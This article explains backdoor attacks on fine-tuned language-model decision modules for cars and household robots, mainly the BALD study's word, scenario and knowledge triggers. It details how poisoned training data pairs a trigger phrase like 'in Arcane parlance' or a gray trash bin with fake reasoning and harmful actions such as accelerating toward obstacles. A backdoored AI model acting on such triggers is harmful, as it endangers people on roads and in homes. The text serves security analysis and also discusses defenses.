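# Word, scenario and knowledge-injection triggers in fine-tuned language-model decision modules

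## What is a language-model decision module, and how can it be backdoored?

A language-model decision module is the part of a vehicle or robot in which a large language model reads a text description of the situation and outputs an action or a plan. The output might be a lane change for a car, or a list of steps for a household robot to put a glass back in the cabinet. Developers often train a general-purpose model further on examples of their own task, and an attacker can use this extra training to insert a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

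The trigger can be a rare word in the instruction (a word trigger) or an ordinary situation, such as a gray trash bin in the lane (a scenario trigger). It can also be an accurate record that contains the rare word, in a database the model consults (a knowledge trigger). *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) provides the main comparison of the three. Its framework is called BALD, for backdoor attacks against language-model decision-making systems.

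### One decision from start to finish

One example is a car on a two-lane highway in HighwayEnv, a simple traffic simulator. The simulator already holds the exact position and speed of every vehicle, so there is no camera. A program calculates the time to collision for each lane, which is how many seconds the car could keep going there before hitting something. A fixed template then turns the numbers into a few sentences of English. The language model receives these sentences along with its standing instructions, one or two worked examples, and a traffic rule that tells it to take the lane with the larger time to collision.

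The model then writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it decides. It lists the lanes it can reach, compares the two times and names a lane. The simulator carries out the choice, the traffic moves on, and the cycle starts again with a new description.

On a real road, something has to turn images into text. Jiao and colleagues used GPT-4 to do this for nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. GPT-4 received the first few frames of a scene, along with a speed and a navigation instruction that the researchers had sampled at random, and wrote a description. The decision module received only this description, so it could not account for a pedestrian the text left out, and it would treat a trash bin as present if the text mentioned one. An attacker therefore needs to get the trigger into the text, by whatever means.

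Some systems add a lookup before the model answers. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): the system searches a database for records that resemble the current situation and adds them to the model's input. In the BALD experiments a smaller language model, Sentence-BERT, turns the current description and every stored record into vectors $u$ and $v$ and scores each pair by the cosine of the angle between them,

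$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The record with the highest score goes into the prompt, where the decision module treats it as a relevant precedent.

Household robots work in much the same way, but the language model's output is longer. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) divides such a robot into a planning module, a translation module that turns the plan into commands the hardware accepts, an execution module, and a feedback loop that reports the new state of the world to the planner. In VirtualHome, an apartment simulator, the language model gets a list of objects, a list of permitted actions, an example and a task. It responds with a short Python-style program, which the simulator runs line by line.

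### Why developers fine-tune these models, and what retrieval adds

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on examples from one task. It takes far less computation than training a model from scratch, and the model keeps most of what it learned before. Jiao and colleagues measured how much clean fine-tuning improved three models. The shares of correct decisions before and after were as follows.

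| Model | HighwayEnv, original | HighwayEnv, fine-tuned | nuScenes, original | nuScenes, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68.8% | 100.0% | 48.0% | 72.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.9% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| PaLM2 | 61.3% | 99.2% | 66.0% | 74.0% |

The HighwayEnv gains are less impressive than they look, because the task is to say which of two numbers is larger, and a single line of ordinary code would score 100%. Fine-tuning there mostly helped models that got this easy comparison wrong or strayed from the required format. The nuScenes task is harder and the gains are smaller. The case for fine-tuning is weak in VirtualHome. GPT-3.5's success rate there rose from 0.37 to 0.40, with a spread of 0.17 across three runs, so the increase could easily be noise. It is hard to agree with Jiao and colleagues that this result is similar to the driving results.

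Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the common shortcut. The developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times d},\; B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d},\; r \ll d.$$

The driving study *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) applies LoRA with $r = 32$ to LLaMA-7B, whose attention matrices measure 4,096 by 4,096. Each of those matrices holds about 16.8 million weights, while the two thin matrices trained in its place hold about 262,000 between them, or 1.6% as many. After training, the developer can fold the product $BA$ into $W$, which leaves the model's size and shape unchanged. Jiao and colleagues used LoRA for LLaMA2-7B and the providers' own fine-tuning services for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2. Training fewer weights makes fine-tuning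 easier for attackers as well as honest developers.

RAG supplies recent or specialized knowledge without changing the model's weights, and a developer can update the database at any time. On HighwayEnv, it raised the original GPT-3.5 from 68.8% to 77.4% and the original PaLM2 from 61.3% to 87.1%. On nuScenes, however, the original LLaMA2-7B fell from 50% to 2% because it stopped answering in the required format once retrieval lengthened its input.

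Later work casts more doubt on the benefit of retrieval. Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, gave a text-fed driver in the HighwayEnv simulator a memory of its own past drives and repeated the experiment with ten separate sets of drives. Each of the two retrieval designs they tested this way beat a driver with no memory in only one of the ten sets, and on average each lowered the share of collision-free merges by about 20 percentage points. Irrelevant filler text of the same length did at least as well as the memories. These results come from one simulator and mostly one small model (GPT-4o-mini), so they don't show that retrieval is useless for driving. But they suggest that a developer should check whether the database improves driving enough to justify keeping it, since it also gives attackers a way in.

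### What the attacker does

A backdoor differs from a jailbreak, in which someone talks a model out of its safety rules while it is running. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, explain that a jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas a backdoor enters during training or fine-tuning and lies dormant until a particular input or environmental cue activates it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, trace a backdoor through implantation, dormancy, activation and expression. They add a reinforcement phase, in which a system that learns from its own history may store the bad outcome as legitimate experience.

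In BALD's threat model, the attacker has full control of the fine-tuning. The attacker trains a general model on a driving or household task with poisoned examples mixed in, then uploads the result to a public site such as Hugging Face. Users pick the model because it beats general-purpose models at the task and roughly matches an honestly fine-tuned one. Since nobody else sees the training data, the attacker can use as much poison as the backdoor needs, as long as clean performance holds up. Assuming full control favors the attacker, who would have a much harder job if they could only slip a few poisoned examples into somebody else's dataset.

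The route also suits LLaMA2-7B better than the other tested models because its weights are public, so anyone can modify and re-upload them. A GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 model fine-tuned through a provider's service stays on the provider's servers, so the attacker has no file to upload to Hugging Face and would have to offer access to the model as a service instead.

Jiao and colleagues write the attacker's aims as three minimization problems. $M_{\theta_0}$ is the clean model and $M_{\theta'}$ is the backdoored one. The input consists of worked examples $d$, a query $q$ describing the current scene and, if present, a trigger $t$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far one response is from another, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over situations.

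The triggered action should succeed, so the backdoored model's response to a triggered input should be as close as possible to the response the attacker has chosen, $r_{\text{attack}}$:

$$\min_{\theta',\,t}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_{\theta'}(d,q,t),\; r_{\text{attack}})\big].$$

Clean behavior should survive, so without a trigger the two models should answer alike:

$$\min_{\theta',\,t}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_{\theta'}(d,q),\; M_{\theta_0}(d,q))\big].$$

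And a clean model should ignore the trigger, because a phrase that visibly upset any model would draw attention to itself:

$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_{\theta_0}(d,q,t),\; M_{\theta_0}(d,q))\big].$$

The notation suits word triggers best because it treats the trigger as something added to an otherwise normal query. A scenario trigger is the scene itself, so if the trash bin is removed, the query describes a different road, on which a clean model should also behave differently. The main difficulty with scenario triggers is preserving clean behavior in scenes that closely resemble the trigger scene.

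### What each trigger requires at run time

Training is the same kind of work for all three triggers. The differences appear once the victim's car or robot is running.

| Trigger | Where it enters | What the attacker must be able to do | Internal intrusion, as classified in BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | The query | Insert a word into the model's live input | Yes |
| Scenario | The physical scene | Place an object, or wait for the scene to occur | No |
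| Knowledge | The knowledge database | Get a marked record into the database and have the system retrieve it | No |

The word trigger requires the most access, because the attacker has to write into the live input of a moving car. Someone who has already broken into the car this way might have more direct ways of causing a crash. The scenario trigger requires the least access, since putting a trash bin on a road takes no computer skills.

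Jiao and colleagues put "No" for internal intrusion under the knowledge trigger, but they also assume that the attacker has limited access to the database, since the malicious record has to be inserted there. Inserting it may be easy if the database takes contributions from the public and very hard if the manufacturer maintains it in-house. The attacker does not need to know how the retriever works internally or have any contact with the query.

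BALD's attacker doesn't fit the usual security labels either. Huang and colleagues sort attackers into white-box (full knowledge of the system), gray-box (partial knowledge) and black-box (access only through ordinary user inputs). BALD's attacker knows the language model completely, having trained it, but may know almost nothing about the vehicle around it.

### The testbeds and the measurements

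Each testbed has its own harmful action. On HighwayEnv, the backdoored model picks the lane with less time before a collision. On nuScenes, it accelerates toward an obstacle in its path. Its other options are to slow down, keep its speed, or change lanes to the left or right. Real recordings rarely contain a trash bin in the middle of the road, so the researchers also staged such scenes for training in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. In VirtualHome, the robot fetches a knife and puts it on the bed.

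These tests are small and do not show that an attack would cause a physical accident. The nuScenes evaluation uses 50 scenes, so each scene counts for two percentage points. GPT-4 supplied both the descriptions and the correct answers. Three people checked ten of those answers, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority about 90% of the time. Accuracy on nuScenes is therefore close to a measure of agreement with GPT-4. Because nuScenes is a recording, a successful attack there means that the model output the decision to accelerate, not that a car moved. Jiao and colleagues reasonably attribute the small scale to a lack of large text-based driving datasets, but it still limits what a difference of a few points can show.

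The models under attack are GPT-3.5, which first appeared in 2022, and LLaMA2-7B and PaLM2, both from 2023.

Four measurements recur in the comparison of triggers:

- **Accuracy** is the share of ordinary, untriggered inputs on which the model makes the correct decision. VirtualHome uses a success rate for finished tasks instead, along with a partial success rate.
- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of triggered inputs on which the model takes the attacker's action. In VirtualHome an attack counts as a success if the knife ends up on the bed, whatever else the robot did. For the knowledge trigger there are two versions, one over all the test scenes and one over only those in which the system retrieved the marked record.
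- **False alarm rate (FAR)** applies to scenario triggers. It is the share of boundary scenarios on which the backdoor fires, a boundary scenario being a scene close to the trigger scene but not identical, such as a blue trash bin instead of a gray one.
- **Benign distinguishability rate (BDR)** is the change in a *clean* model's accuracy when the trigger word is added to its input. A value near zero means that a clean model takes little notice of the word.

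In VirtualHome, the scenario trigger is any task that involves the kitchen. Six of the ten standard test tasks do, so Jiao and colleagues had to replace the test set with 19 tasks that don't involve the kitchen, and GPT-4 again supplied the reference answers. The clean success rate of this backdoored model therefore isn't comparable with the others.

### How common such modules are in 2026

Researchers still build decision modules that read only text, such as Jia and Li's HighwayEnv driver. In *LUNA-AD* (2026), Yao, Liu and colleagues present a driving system that receives a text description of the road layout, the position, heading and speed of each nearby vehicle, and the color of the traffic light. They had a group of larger models reason through traffic situations, then trained a lightweight model on the results and gave it a retrieval memory. BALD attacks almost exactly this kind of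 system, a small, fine-tuned model that takes text as input and is backed by a database. The household planner in *TGPO* (2026) works from a written instruction and a structured graph of rooms, furniture and objects.

Companies that build vehicles and robots have largely turned to vision-language-action models instead. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this shift in driving, from early systems that attached a language model to a driving pipeline to models that take camera images and language together and produce a driving action. Some of these models use a single network, while others pair a slow model that reasons about the scene with a fast planner that steers.

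Speed is a major reason for the split. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026) reports that a driving control loop has to close within roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds, while a vision-language model on typical onboard hardware takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to produce one answer. The developers of LUNA-AD trained a lightweight model partly to cut this delay. Some other systems use language only during training, so there is no instruction text at run time in which a word trigger could appear. Others call the language model only when a scene looks difficult, and one design that Guo and Su describe does so in about 15% of scenarios.

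Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a split system of this kind in a working robotaxi service. A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model fine-tuned on Waymo's own driving data handles rare situations that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A separate validation layer in the car then checks the planned trajectory. BALD's driving tests have no such check, and an attack counts as successful as soon as the model outputs a decision to accelerate toward an obstacle. In a car with a competent validation layer, the decision would still have to pass that check.

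These systems still use text. Waymo's slides for a 2026 conference list text prompts as an input alongside sensor data. Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA's open driving model with 34 billion parameters, takes language and video from up to seven cameras. Besides a trajectory, it can output short decisions such as yield, stop or change lanes, which a separate planner can act on. These outputs are similar to those in BALD's driving tests. NVIDIA also offers the model as a starting point for other developers, under a license that lets them fine-tune it and redistribute the result. BALD's attacker relies on this kind of exchange, in which one party downloads a model that another has trained.

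Household robots are also moving toward image input. Google DeepMind (2026) pairs a vision-language model that plans tasks lasting several minutes with a vision-language-action model that moves the robot. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Caltech connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a library of ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The model then directed a humanoid robot as it tidied a kitchen it had never seen. This is the VirtualHome setup with a real robot and real images. But the researchers did no training for that kitchen and no additional policy learning, so there is no fine-tuning step in which BALD's attacker could plant the backdoor.

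## How does a rare word in an instruction change the action?

Jiao and colleagues illustrate their word trigger, BALD-word, with a car in the left lane of a two-lane highway in HighwayEnv. The time to collision is 1.2 seconds in the left lane and 4.2 seconds in the right. The traffic rule favors the lane with the longer time, so the car should move right.

Now the attacker adds the phrase "in Arcane parlance" to the sentence about the left lane without changing either number. The backdoored model lists the two lanes as usual. It then cites an "Arcane parlance rule", identifies the left lane as having the larger time to collision, and selects left. This reasoning contradicts the figures in the input, 1.2 and 4.2.

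The model may have learned to take the lane with the smaller time, to take whichever lane the phrase is attached to, or just to go left. All three rules give the same wrong answer in this example, and an overall ASR can't separate them. The second rule would be the most useful to an attacker, who could then steer the car by moving the phrase.

### Choosing a phrase, then training it in

The attacker's aims, as written in the previous section, involve two unknowns, the trigger $t$ and the new weights $\theta'$. Solving for both at once would mean fine-tuning a new model for every candidate phrase. Jiao and colleagues instead test phrases in prompts first. They put a candidate into the worked examples and check that it can trigger the bad behavior and that it doesn't disturb a clean model's answers. Once a phrase passes, they keep it fixed and fine-tune the model.

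Their justification is earlier theoretical work that treats learning from examples in a prompt as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. The idea is easiest to see in a simplified attention layer, the part of a language model that lets one piece of text draw on another. Suppose the layer has weights $W_0$ and receives a query vector $q$, and the examples in the prompt contribute key vectors $k_i$ and value vectors $v_i$. Then

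$$W_0 q + \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q) \;=\; \Big(W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q.$$

The left side of the equation keeps the weights fixed, and the examples add something to the output. The right side produces the same output from a layer whose weights have shifted, as they would after a few steps of training. The equality holds only roughly for real attention layers because they include a further nonlinear step. Testing phrases in prompts therefore takes little compute and helps discard bad ones, but it gives little indication of how strong the trained backdoor will be.

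The method for finding a phrase comes from *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an attack on models that reason step by step. They asked a language model for a rare phrase of two to five words that would leave the answers to a set of questions unchanged. They also tried a short string of symbols, which works but which a spelling check might remove. They had already attached "In arcane parlance" to school math problems. Jiao and colleagues describe finding the phrase as optimizing the trigger, which overstates a step that consists of asking a model for a suggestion and testing it.

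In the second stage, the attacker mixes poisoned examples into the clean training data. Each poisoned example contains the phrase, some reasoning that treats the phrase as a rule, and the harmful action. The clean examples preserve normal behavior. The phrase goes next to a lane on HighwayEnv, after the scene description on nuScenes, and in the name of the chore in VirtualHome. In VirtualHome, the reasoning consists of comments in the generated program. When the chore's name contains the phrase, the model skips the chore and writes only the code for moving the knife.

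### Why poison the reasoning as well as the answer?

Because the reasoning $r$ comes before the action $a$, the action depends on both the input $x$ and the reasoning already on the page:

$$P(r, a \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\; P(a \mid x, r).$$

If the reasoning correctly concludes that the right lane is safer, a model trained on consistent examples will then give "left lane" a very low probability. An attacker who changes only the answer therefore has to train the model to produce an action that contradicts its reasoning. If the attacker also inserts false reasoning that supports the bad action, that action becomes a likely continuation.

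Xiang and colleagues have the clearest evidence on this question, although their attack uses prompts, not fine-tuning. It adds a trigger phrase, a false reasoning step and a changed answer to worked examples in the prompt. Two versions without the false step never exceeded an attack success rate (ASR) of 18.3% on any of six reasoning benchmarks. With the step, average ASR ranged from 76.6% on Llama2 to 97.0% on GPT-4. When the researchers asked GPT-4 what the phrase meant, its answers usually described a specific extra operation if the examples included the false step. Without the step, its answers gave the phrase no significant role.

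Poisoning the reasoning alone doesn't work well. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters so that its reasoning on certain math problems drifted into solving a different problem. They left the final answers in the training data correct. With the most poison, 63.75% of the reasoning traces drifted this way, but only 14% of the final answers were poisoned. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that their design partly explains this gap, since every poisoned example taught the model to give a right answer after wrong reasoning. When they also poisoned the answers for one of the three links between problems, the rate of poisoned answers reached 84% for that link and stayed at about 14% for the other two.

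BALD-word poisons both parts, so it avoids both problems. But Jiao and colleagues don't report a version that poisons only the action, and it's unclear how much the invented rule adds once an attacker can fine-tune. A later robot experiment, described below, got a high success rate without any reasoning.

### Success rates and the amount of poison

BALD-word reached a 100% attack success rate (ASR) on all three models in both driving testbeds. The table compares it with BadChain, which Jiao and colleagues ran against versions of the same models fine-tuned on clean data.

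| Model and testbed | ASR, BALD-word | ASR, BadChain | Clean accuracy, BALD-word | Clean accuracy, honest fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HighwayEnv | 100% | 12.9% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, HighwayEnv | 100% | 48.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| PaLM2, HighwayEnv | 100% | 5.6% | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| GPT-3.5, nuScenes | 100% | 22.0% | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, nuScenes | 100% | 26.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
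| PaLM2, nuScenes | 100% | 10.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% |

Poisoned models are about as accurate on clean inputs as unpoisoned fine-tuned models. On nuScenes they differ by one or two scenes out of 50, so the small gains for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 don't show that poisoning helps. In VirtualHome, where Jiao and colleagues attacked only GPT-3.5, the attack success rate was 1.00. The poisoned model's success rate on ordinary chores was 0.47, against 0.40 for the unpoisoned fine-tuned model, a difference well within the noise.

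The perfect scores also come from small samples. A backdoor that worked 94% of the time would still succeed in all 50 trials in about one experiment out of 22. The attack clearly works almost all the time on these tests, but the table doesn't prove that it never fails.

The attack needed little poisoned data. Jiao and colleagues varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data from 2.5% to 10%. At 7.5%, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100% on both GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2. That ratio means 75 poisoned examples for every 1,000 clean ones, or about 7% of all the data.

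However, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained software agents to leak a user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 training runs on a small Qwen model, and found that whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. They counted a backdoor as installed if its ASR reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

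The 7.5% threshold can't be universal. Jiao and colleagues drew their clean nuScenes training data from 50 scenes, and 7.5% of 50 is about four. If they ran the ratio test on that dataset, a handful of poisoned examples was enough. A rare phrase that always leads to the same action is probably much easier to learn than a change of year in a long conversation. But the finding in SilentCall is still a good reason not to apply 7.5% to a larger dataset, where it would mean far more poisoned examples than the attack needs.

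The number of examples required matters most to an attacker who lacks BALD's full control of the training data.

### What the BadChain comparison does and doesn't settle

BadChain works through the prompt and does not change the model's weights. The attacker adds the trigger, a false reasoning step and the wrong answer to some of the worked examples in the prompt, then adds the trigger to the query. Its attack success rate was between 5.6% and 48.4% on the driving tests and 0.20 in VirtualHome. On HighwayEnv, it also lowered accuracy when the trigger was absent, from 100% to 79.0% for LLaMA2 and from 99.2% to 83.9% for PaLM2.

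The lowest score may not reflect a working attack. PaLM2 chose the attacker's lane on 5.6% of triggered HighwayEnv questions, but it got 16.1% of the untriggered ones wrong with the tampered examples in its prompt. Because there are two lanes to choose from, some answers counted as successful attacks will be ordinary mistakes.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models much more robust to attacks through the prompt. This is plausible, since a model trained repeatedly on one routine relies less on copying the example in its prompt. But they compare BadChain's scores on fine-tuned driving models with its original scores on general-purpose models solving math and commonsense questions, so both the task and the training differ. Running BadChain on the driving models before fine-tuning would have separated the two effects, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

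BadChain's main scores are also inflated compared with BALD's. Xiang and colleagues also report a stricter measure that counts only responses that give the exact answer the attacker wanted. On a set of hard math problems, Llama2 with a phrase trigger had an ASR of 89.1% but gave the intended answer only 6.7% of the time, because the model would adopt the false step and then get the arithmetic wrong. BALD counts actions, so its 100% is a stronger result than 90% on BadChain's main measure.

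The comparison shows that an attacker who can fine-tune the model is far better off than one who can only edit its prompt. This isn't surprising, since the two have very different access to the model.

### Somebody has to insert the phrase

BALD-word's main weakness is that the trigger phrase must be in the running system's query. No driver is likely to say "in Arcane parlance", and neither the program that fills in the HighwayEnv template nor a camera captioner would write it, so the attacker has to break into the system while it is running to insert it. Other word-trigger attacks on robots share this problem. In *MuTRAP* (2025), any one of several trigger words makes a robot's task planner produce a harmful plan, and the attacker can switch between words to avoid suspicion, but one of them still has to get into the task description.

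One way around this is a trigger that the system produces itself. In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) hid a rule in the standing instructions of a simulated four-legged robot, telling it to stop after a particular sequence of three movements. They used no fine-tuning, and the trigger was the robot's own recent history. The rule worked in all ten trials of every setting with two of the three language models, and missed once with the third, when the robot left the room before the test began. However, the researchers inserted the three movements into the robot's history by hand, so the experiment shows that the models obey such a rule but not how often the sequence would occur in normal use.

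The other way is to pick words that users say anyway, which is what the next study did.

### A robot that ignored its own poisoned words

Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, traced the effect of a word trigger from the instruction to a robot's movement. The robot runs on ROS 2, a widely used software framework in which separate programs exchange messages. One program passes the user's instruction to a language model, which returns a command with a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration in JSON, a plain-text data format. Another program converts the command into a message for the motors. Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested the system in Turtlesim, a simple simulator, and on a small physical robot car.

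The attacker in this study publishes a poisoned LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) and has no access to the robot afterwards. The trigger is "robot car", a phrase that a user might easily include in an instruction, and the harmful action is a left turn. Because users supply the trigger themselves, the attacker doesn't need to break into the running system, but also can't control when the backdoor fires. It will fire whenever somebody uses the phrase, including during testing.

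Xie and Wei-Kocsis fine-tuned four open models, each with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral, and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They built two training sets, each with about 500 clean and 300 poisoned examples. The poisoning ratio, which BALD defines relative to the clean data, was 60%, eight times the ratio that Jiao and colleagues needed.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis's first training set poisoned what they call the reasoning level. The model learned to turn an instruction into a short phrase such as "move forward", and to write "turn left" if the trigger was present. The trigger changed this intermediate text, but the robot's software then prompted the model again for the JSON command. The model usually went back to what the user had asked for, and the robot drove normally. They report that the attack did not reliably reach the motors, but they don't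 give a success rate.

The second training set linked the trigger directly to a JSON command for a left turn, and this time the attack worked. The average attack success rate (ASR) was about 83%, counting a success only when the robot turned left after the user had asked for something else. Accuracy on clean instructions stayed above 93%, and the robot still responded in under a second.

The intermediate text in the first condition was a two-word command, and the model's second answer didn't have to follow from it, so "reasoning" is a loose description. The experiment is better evidence about output formats, because a backdoor that the attacker trained in one format did not carry over when the software required another from the same model. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, describes the same constraint on attackers, who must make a model trained in one software environment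 produce commands that the victim's environment will accept.

### Checking each command with a second model

Xie and Wei-Kocsis also tested a defense in which a second, clean model (Llama 3 with eight billion parameters) checks whether the proposed JSON command matches the user's instruction. If it doesn't, the software blocks the command and issues a warning. This reduced the attack success rate from 83% to about 20% and rarely interfered with legitimate commands.

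The drawback was a longer delay between instruction and movement, which rose from under one second to between eight and nine seconds. A car at 30 meters per second covers at least 240 meters in that time, and the collision in the lane example is only 1.2 seconds away. A household robot deciding how to wash the dishes could probably tolerate the delay.

The check is oddly slow, given that the first model is about the same size and answers in under a second. Xie and Wei-Kocsis attribute the delay to running two models and comparing meanings, but a verifier that gave a short verdict on faster hardware might be much faster. They had already ruled out models with around three billion parameters as a shortcut because their judgments were inconsistent.

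Pallakonda and colleagues reduced the average delay to about 520 milliseconds by checking commands in two steps. A tiny classifier checks every command in about four milliseconds, and only the suspicious ones, 43% in their test, go to a larger model that reads the conversation. This caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But all the malicious commands were the same data upload, which looks dangerous whatever the user has asked for. A left turn looks normal unless it is compared with the instruction, so a robot would probably have to send most of its commands to the slower model.

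The check for BALD's highway task doesn't need a second language model, since comparing the two times to collision is enough. The check is harder on nuScenes, where it requires judging from a description whether accelerating is sensible.

### Would BALD's actions reach the controls?

The failure of reasoning-level poisoning mostly doesn't count against BALD-word, which uses elaborate false rules but also poisons the final action, in the format the software requires. On HighwayEnv, the poisoned response ends with the name of a lane. On nuScenes, the reasoning and the decision are two fields of one JSON reply. In VirtualHome, the output is code that the simulator executes. Nothing prompts the model again between the poisoned text and the action, so BALD-word is much closer to the version of the robot attack that succeeded.

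The result shows how a developer might break the attack by accident. If a company downloaded a backdoored model trained to name a lane, then asked it for a steering angle or a list of coordinates, the trigger phrase would still be in the query, but the model would never have learned a harmful response in that format. Jiao and colleagues didn't test such a change. It is less likely under their threat model, because a developer who picks a model for its driving scores has good reason to use the format it was trained on.

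The reasoning matters less in many newer driving systems, which take camera images and output a path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the written reasoning of four such models and compared how far the planned path moved with how far it moved when they blanked out the cameras. For NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the reasoning to call for a different maneuver moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA and ORION, the average was about 3%. Alpamayo 1.5's path also matched the direction, left or right, given in its own unedited reasoning in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance.

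Other tests support this. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), contradictory rationales, such as emergency braking and hard acceleration, led to nearly identical paths as long as the model had camera images or the car's recent motion. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), two driving models produced correct reasoning for waiting at a red light, but both planned a swerve after the researchers added a small sideways error to the text giving the car's velocity. Text can therefore still change the path these models plan, but the change may come from numbers in the text rather than from reasoning.

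Poisoning only the reasoning of such a model would probably achieve little, although these studies all used models without backdoors. BALD's attacker could pair the trigger directly with a dangerous path, as Xie and Wei-Kocsis paired theirs with a JSON command, and leave the written reasoning looking sensible.

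## How can the description of an ordinary scene act as a trigger?

In a scenario-trigger attack, which Jiao and colleagues call BALD-scene, the victim's own system produces the trigger text when it describes the scene. If someone leaves a gray trash bin in the lane, the car's camera records it, the program that describes the road mentions it, and the description goes into the decision module's prompt. The attacker doesn't need access to the car's computers, whereas a word trigger works only if somebody inserts an odd phrase into the running system.

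The BALD paper compares BALD-scene to alignment in reverse. Developers train chat models to behave differently in a particular kind of situation, for example to refuse when a request is harmful. BALD-scene uses the same kind of training to make a model respond harmfully to an everyday situation.

In exchange, the attacker loses some control, because the backdoor can react to any gray trash bin in the lane, whoever left it there, in every car that runs the model. The car also hits the trigger itself, and hitting a trash bin is usually much less serious than hitting a person. A separate collision check like the one in Waymo's cars would be designed to detect such obstacles. Jiao and colleagues mention a pedestrian ahead as another possible trigger but didn't test it.

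### Building the training data

Jiao and colleagues defined the trash-bin scenes in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenarios, and staged them in the CARLA simulator. The definition requires a gray trash bin in front of the car in every scene and lets other details vary. They used it to produce 42 scenes and saved pictures from a camera on the simulated car.

GPT-4 then described the pictures, as it did for nuScenes, and added reasoning and a sensible decision. It also received random speeds and navigation instructions, which made the decisions more varied. Without them, GPT-4 tended to make cautious decisions, either to slow down or to continue as before.

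In the last step, a language model rewrote these examples. For the trigger scenes, it changed the decision to "accelerate" and adjusted the reasoning to fit. For the boundary scenarios, it kept the correct decision but changed the color of the bin or replaced the bin with something else, such as a mailbox. Jiao and colleagues used a language model instead of writing the harmful reasoning by hand because they worried that openly malicious text would damage the fine-tuned model's general safety training and make the tampering easier to notice. The rewritten reasoning contains bland justifications, such as keeping traffic moving.

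The standard recipe used 42 trigger scenes, 21 boundary scenarios and clean examples from 50 recorded nuScenes drives. If each drive supplied one example, the trigger scenes alone equaled 84% of the number of clean examples, whereas 7.5% was enough for the word trigger. BALD-scene therefore depends much more than the word trigger does on the assumption that the attacker controls the whole training set.

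The researchers also told GPT-4 that every scene contained a gray trash bin, and that it should make one up if it couldn't see one. This is a reasonable way to get consistent training data, but even the training descriptions therefore don't show that GPT-4 would notice the bin without help.

### An invented law

Before deciding, the backdoored model writes a short summary of the situation and checks it against a made-up rule, the "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front". If the scene satisfies the law, the model starts a special kind of reasoning that ends in acceleration; otherwise it reasons normally. Jiao and colleagues call this contrastive reasoning.

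The verdict works as a switch. Let $x$ be the description, $a$ the action, and $z$ the verdict, with $z=1$ if the model writes that the law applies and $z=0$ if it writes that it doesn't. Then

$$P(a \mid x) = P(z{=}1 \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, z{=}1) + P(z{=}0 \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, z{=}0).$$

Once the model has written $z=1$, it tends to accelerate, because every training example with that verdict ended that way. The model then mainly has to get the verdict right, which takes only a brief check of the object and its color. Without the verdict, it would have to learn opposite decisions for descriptions that differ by a word or two, even though the reasoning between description and decision is similar. In Jiao and colleagues' tests, adding the verdict let the attack keep most of its success rate while limiting false alarms.

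One example describes a city street with roadworks on one side, other vehicles nearby and a pedestrian crossing ahead. The navigation instruction is to stay in lane and go straight, but a gray trash bin stands directly in the way. The model writes that the scene satisfies the law and that the usual response might be to report a navigation error or ask a human for help. It then writes that the situation could be used for "speed management training" and outputs a decision to speed up slightly to pass the bin safely.

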